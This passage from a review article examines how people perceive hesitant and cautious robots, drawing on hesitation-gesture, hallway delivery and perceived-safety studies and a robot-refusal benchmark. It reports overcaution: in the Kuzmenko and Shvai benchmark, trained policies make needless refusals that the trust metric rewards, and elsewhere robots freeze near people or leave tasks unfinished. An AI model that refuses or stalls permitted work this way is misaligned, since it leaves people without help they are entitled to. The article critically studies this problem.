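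The robot could also stop and ask, which suits slow conflicts like the wine rack. It could do this when it predicts that the remaining budget is too small to finish the task. Asking works only if the robot notices the conflict, and the models that Yeke and colleagues tested usually failed to notice without detailed prompting. The robot also has to be safe while it waits. An arm can usually hold its position, but a walking robot can fall over if its motors cut out, and a robot that stops in a doorway during a fire blocks the way out.

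## How do people judge hesitant and cautious robots?

People readily recognise hesitation in a robot's movements, and it can help them work with the robot when they can see the reason for it. A robot that slows down or stops for no visible reason can make people less comfortable, even when it is no more dangerous. The experiments roughly show how much time caution takes, but not how much it raises or lowers people's trust in the robot.

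### Reaching for the same object

When two people reach for the same object, one of them usually pauses or draws back and the other goes ahead. In *Did you see it hesitate?*, AJung Moon and colleagues (2011) at the University of British Columbia tested whether a robot arm could use the same signal. They recorded people reaching for things with and without hesitation, and made a robot arm repeat the movements. They then showed recordings of the people and the robot to 86 survey respondents, who recognised hesitation in the robot arm too.

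Moon (2012), in *What should a robot do?*, used the acceleration pattern of human hesitations to design robot movements and tested them in a task that people shared with a robot. When the person and the robot moved toward the same thing, the arm either hesitated in this human-like way or avoided the collision abruptly, as industrial robots typically do. People noticed the hesitation, but it did not significantly improve or harm their opinion of the robot or the team's performance.

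Moon's 2017 thesis, *Negotiating with robots*, describes a robot that adjusts its hesitation in real time so that it and the person can settle who goes first. Conflicts ended sooner and the team did significantly better on the task, without putting the person at risk. *Design of Hesitation Gestures for Nonverbal Human-Robot Negotiation of Conflicts* (Moon and colleagues, 2021) reports that this kind of negotiation also worked better than simply stopping.

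The two sets of experiments differ in more than the gesture, so we can't tell from them exactly why the later robot did better. One plausible reason is that people have to guess whether a stopped robot will start again, while a negotiating robot responds to what they do next.

### What does a pause tell people?

In Moon's experiments, the person could see why the robot hesitated because their own hand was reaching for the same object. Without such a cue, people may recognise hesitation but disagree about what it means.

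In *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) showed 55 people online animations of a robot arm approaching an object. The "hesitant" version moved more slowly than the "confident" version, paused five times and drew back 5 cm three times. Participants first described the movement in their own words, and the most common word was "confused". When they then chose from a list that included "none" and "other", 34 picked "hesitant" and 14 picked "fearful".

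The researchers then changed one feature of a movement at a time and asked people which version expressed hesitation, or fear, more strongly. Each cell gives the number who chose the version with the listed feature, then the number who chose the other. The rest saw no difference or saw the expression in neither version.

| Feature | More hesitant | More fearful |
|---|---|---|
| Longer pauses | 36 vs 5 | 37 vs 6 |
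| More retreats | 54 vs 1 | 45 vs 3 |
| Slower approach | 37 vs 5 | 37 vs 7 |

The same three changes made the arm look both more hesitant and more fearful, so people can tell from a pause that something is wrong, but not what. Bector and colleagues also cite earlier work in which observers associated hesitant arm movements with lower competence and a lower chance of success.

In an online experiment with 167 people, *Impact of nonverbal robot behaviour on human teachers' perceptions* varied a learning robot's gaze, arm speed and types of pauses. These changes affected how confident and eager to learn the robot seemed. Looking like a learner might be useful for a robot that needs teaching, but a household might not want its robot to look inexperienced whenever it is being careful.

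In *Dance2Hesitate*, Bangalore Raghu, Soukhovei and colleagues (2026) note that people may interpret a slow approach as caution in one setting and as a malfunction in another. They asked dancers to guide a robot arm towards a tower of wooden blocks with slight, significant or extreme hesitancy, and published the 66 recorded movements. They haven't yet tested how observers interpret these movements.

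People watching a constrained policy are likely to find its pauses hard to interpret, because the pauses often come from a penalty that rose too high in training or from an overestimate of danger, and they can't see either one. None of the training methods described earlier rewards a robot for making its reasons clear.

### Speed and distance in shared work

Moving more carefully around people doesn't always slow the work down. Lasota and Shah (2015), in *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration*, had people do a shared task with a robot that planned its movements around them and with one that always took the shortest path. With the first robot:

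- people finished the task 5.57% faster
- the person and the robot moved at the same time 19.9% more
- the robot was idle 17.3% less
- the distance between them was 15.1% greater

People also felt safer and more comfortable with the cautious robot, and were more satisfied with it as a teammate. It was faster too, probably because a robot that takes the shortest path spends more time waiting for people to get out of its way.

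In *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction*, Lopez, Aycard and colleagues (2026) programmed an arm to avoid people's hands while it moved objects, and varied its top speed and the distance it kept. At every setting, the controller planned to stop the arm before any collision. People without robotics expertise rated the arm as more hesitant, weaker, more fragile and rougher when it slowed down to avoid them than when it sped up. Their workload ratings hardly changed.

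People may also find a robot too slow. In *Leveraging Passive Compliance of Soft Robotics for Physical Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025), people carried objects with a soft robot. Over 60% said it moved more slowly than they preferred. Participants felt less free to move as they wanted than people in earlier studies who had carried objects with a human partner.

### A delivery robot in a hallway

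The most direct recent test of cautious behaviour by a service robot is *Look Further* (Shiba, Obata and colleagues, 2026), from a Toyota subsidiary. It studied a delivery robot intended for apartment hallways, starting with a ten-person pilot study in which researchers controlled the robot behind the scenes. The robot stopped some distance ahead of the person, drove along one side of the hallway the whole way, or started in the middle and moved to the side.

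Participants generally rated stopping lowest. Some felt anxious about the robot that stayed on one side at a constant speed, because they couldn't tell whether it would suddenly change position. They preferred the robot that moved aside, but found it uncomfortably close when it moved at 6 m, and some found it confusing at 10 m. The researchers chose 8 m.

In the main study, 42 people compared four behaviours:

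1. The robot kept a constant speed and avoided the person only at short range.
2. It stopped when it came within 1.2 m of the person.
3. It slowed down within 1.2 m and avoided the person at short range.
4. It moved to the side of the hallway when the person was 8 m away.

When a person and the robot met head-on, participants rated the early move significantly higher than the other three behaviours for safety, smoothness and politeness. At blind corners, where the robot couldn't see people coming, no behaviour was clearly best and preferences varied widely.

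The dimensions help to explain the head-on result. The robot is 65 cm wide and the narrowest hallway it would use is 1.6 m wide, so a robot that stops in the middle leaves less than 50 cm on either side. Moving to one side can leave up to 95 cm on the other. Moving early also gives people more time. If someone walks at 1.2 m/s towards a robot moving at 0.4 m/s, the two close a gap of 8 m in five seconds but a gap of 1.2 m in less than a second.

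An earlier web survey by Tsui and colleagues, cited by Shiba and colleagues, seems to conflict with this. People watched video clips of robots passing someone and rated stopping as the most polite and most trusted behaviour. However, the survey compared stopping only with slowing down, passing normally and passing fast, not with moving aside early. Stopping may look considerate to someone watching a video and still be awkward for the person who has to squeeze past.

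A robot that meets its cost budget by stopping near people, like the freezing robots described earlier, would avoid collisions, but people liked this behaviour less than an early detour. Shiba and colleagues also cite a study by Kamezaki and colleagues in which people reacted better to a blocked robot that signalled to them to move out of its way than to robots that didn't.

### Feeling safe and being safe

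A robot can become safer without making people feel safer, and the reverse can also happen. Tusseyeva, Oleinikov and colleagues (2022) separated the two in *Perceived safety in human–cobot interaction for fixed-path and real-time motion planning algorithms* by testing four ways of controlling an arm, all of which enforced the same kind of safety rule. The arm had to be able to stop before a person could reach it, even if the person moved towards it at 2 m/s. With the paper's values, an arm moving at 1 m/s would have to be at least 80 cm from the person, and one moving at 0.5 m/s at least 48 cm. Closer than about 20 cm, it would have to stop.

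The 48 participants, aged 18 to 38, sorted small parts for four minutes with each of the four versions while the arm moved cubes beside them. Two versions followed a fixed path and slowed down when the person came close. The other two planned a new path as the person moved. One version of each kind also slowed down when a wristband detected a rise in the person's heart rate, to try to calm them.

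| Version | Average time to move a cube |
|---|---|
| Fixed path | 20.0 s |
| Fixed path, slower when heart rate rises | 22.6 s |
| New path planned continuously | 11.8 s |
| New path planned continuously, slower when heart rate rises | 13.5 s |

The extra slowing added 13–15% to the robot's task time and didn't make people feel safer. On the fixed path, perceived safety fell from 4.31 to 4.08 on a five-point scale (p = 0.041), and people reported slightly more nervousness (p = 0.049). Tusseyeva and colleagues suggest that the slower arm stopped more often and that the stops made people anxious.

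This is weak evidence that slowing down makes people feel less safe. The drop is only about a quarter of a standard deviation, and with this many comparisons, a result or two just under 0.05 could be chance. Heart rate also didn't differ significantly between the versions. The results are better evidence against the idea that slowing down reliably reassures people already working with a light, slow arm.

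Getting used to the robot had a larger effect. The average perceived safety rating rose from 3.91 after the first session to 4.27 after the second, whichever version came first. Previous experience with robots made no significant difference.

Predictability seemed to matter more than the extra slowing. When people ranked the four versions from safest (1) to least safe (4), the average rank was 2.15 for the ordinary fixed path and 2.77 for the faster arm that kept changing its path. This fits Heraiz Bekkis (2020), which concluded that perceived uncertainty about a robot's movement is a key determinant of discomfort. These findings are also a reason to be wary of policies that meet a budget by choosing at random between a direct route and a careful one, since people near the robot wouldn't know which to expect.

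### Robots that refuse requests

A cautious robot may also decline a task. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, built the Empathic Ethical Disobedience Gym, a simulated benchmark that scores a robot on how safe its refusals are and how acceptable people would find them. At each step, a simulated person gives a command and the robot receives an imperfect estimate of the command's risk. The robot can comply, ask for clarification, suggest an alternative or refuse in one of four ways: plainly, with a neutral explanation, with an expression of concern ("empathic"), or with an offer of a safer option ("constructive").

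The simulated person's trust is a number that changes after each step:

new trust = (1 − λ) × old trust + gain for a safe outcome − loss for a violation + gain for an explained refusal

Here λ is the rate at which trust fades. Kuzmenko and Shvai estimated the gains and losses from a study of 54 people, mostly based in Ukraine, whose average age was 22. Each person read ten short scenarios in which someone made a clearly risky request, such as asking a robot to lift a crate above its rated capacity. For each scenario, they read one of three responses, chosen at random, and rated it from 1 to 7. Average trust was 2.84 when the robot complied, 6.11 after an empathic refusal and 6.20 after a constructive one.

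These ratings show that people prefer a robot that refuses a dangerous request with an explanation to one that carries it out. They don't show how people react to needless refusals, because every request in the study was risky. Participants also didn't rate plain refusals, requests for clarification, or alternatives suggested without a refusal, so the benchmark's designers had to model people's reactions to these.

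The trust formula also has no penalty for refusing a safe request, and an explained refusal raises trust even if it was unnecessary, so the trust scores can be misleading. In one comparison from the paper, a simple rule that refused whenever the estimated risk passed a threshold made 10.6 refusals per episode, 91% of them justified, and ended with an average simulated trust of 0.26 out of 1. A policy trained by reinforcement learning made 19.2 refusals per episode, 78% of them justified, and had a trust of 0.98, even though it made about four needless refusals per episode compared with the simple rule's one.

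Kuzmenko and Shvai also trained robots with a Lagrange multiplier, which makes theirs one of the few studies to link constrained training to social reactions. The table compares this method with ordinary PPO, PPO with a memory of earlier steps, and a version that blocks actions classed as unsafe. Each cell gives the result with the simulated personalities used in training, then in stress tests with unfamiliar personalities and noisier or altered conditions. "Unsafe compliance" is the share of risky commands that the robot obeyed and that led to a violation.

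| Method | Unsafe compliance | Refusals per episode | Simulated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.7% → 9.9% | 14.2 → 27.9 | 0.94 → 0.46 |
| PPO with memory | 1.9% → 11.4% | 16.6 → 25.5 | 0.97 → 0.56 |
| PPO with blocked actions | 1.3% → 8.3% | 15.6 → 31.2 | 0.99 → 0.58 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 1.5% → 8.9% | 16.9 → 30.1 | 0.97 → 0.46 |

The paper concludes that the Lagrangian robot refuses too much. With familiar personalities, it did refuse 19% more often than ordinary PPO for almost the same safety, and its refusals were slightly less accurate. In the stress tests, however, it refused less often than the robot with blocked actions, and its simulated trust was the same as ordinary PPO's. The paper's summary also overstates the benefit of blocking actions by saying it eliminated unsafe compliance. The rate was still 1.3% in the easier test and 8.3% in the harder one.

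No person interacted with these trained robots. The human data come from written scenarios, and the seven simulated personalities are combinations of settings that the researchers chose. Kuzmenko and Shvai acknowledge that the small sample may not represent other cultures, and that their measures are only proxies for whether people would accept a robot. The benchmark is reasonable for comparing styles of refusal, but designers can't use it to estimate how much trust a robot loses each time it refuses to do something safe.

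### Do these studies give a price for caution?

Lost time is the only drawback of caution that these experiments measure in usable units. At 20 seconds per cube, the arm in the study by Tusseyeva and colleagues would move 100 cubes in about 33 minutes, and the extra slowing would add more than four minutes. This figure doesn't apply to other tasks, and the study by Lasota and Shah shows that careful movement can even save time if it reduces waiting.

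No single figure describes how a robot's caution affects people's trust in it, because researchers asked about different things (politeness, confidence, perceived safety, trust) on different scales, and caution raised some ratings and lowered others depending on how the robot showed it. The effects can also be small. If each person's ratings of two robots have a correlation of 0.5, a study would need about 130 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop the size of the one that Tusseyeva and colleagues reported. Most of the experiments had about 40 to 90 participants.

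The results don't include how often people overrode a cautious robot, finished its task themselves or stopped using it. Those would probably be the most useful measures for someone choosing a cost budget, since a robot can't complete any tasks once its owner switches it off.

The robots in these studies also moved differently from one controlled by a policy trained under constraints. Bector and colleagues used pre-designed animations, Shiba and colleagues used a hand-written rule for changing lanes, and the arms studied by Lopez and colleagues and by Tusseyeva and colleagues followed conventional planners. In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026), a hidden operator drove the robot past 32 people who believed it was moving by itself. A learned policy may hesitate at irregular moments that no designer chose, which people might find harder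 to get used to.

Most of these experiments also compare robots that eventually finish their tasks. The cubes reach the other side of the table and the delivery robot gets down the hallway. In simulation, the main drawback of a tight budget is often that the robot leaves the task unfinished, and the only study here that asked people about an undone task had them judge only dangerous requests. To measure this drawback, researchers could run a constrained policy and an unconstrained version of it on a real robot, give both the same safe and risky household tasks, and record completed tasks, broken rules and how often people step in.
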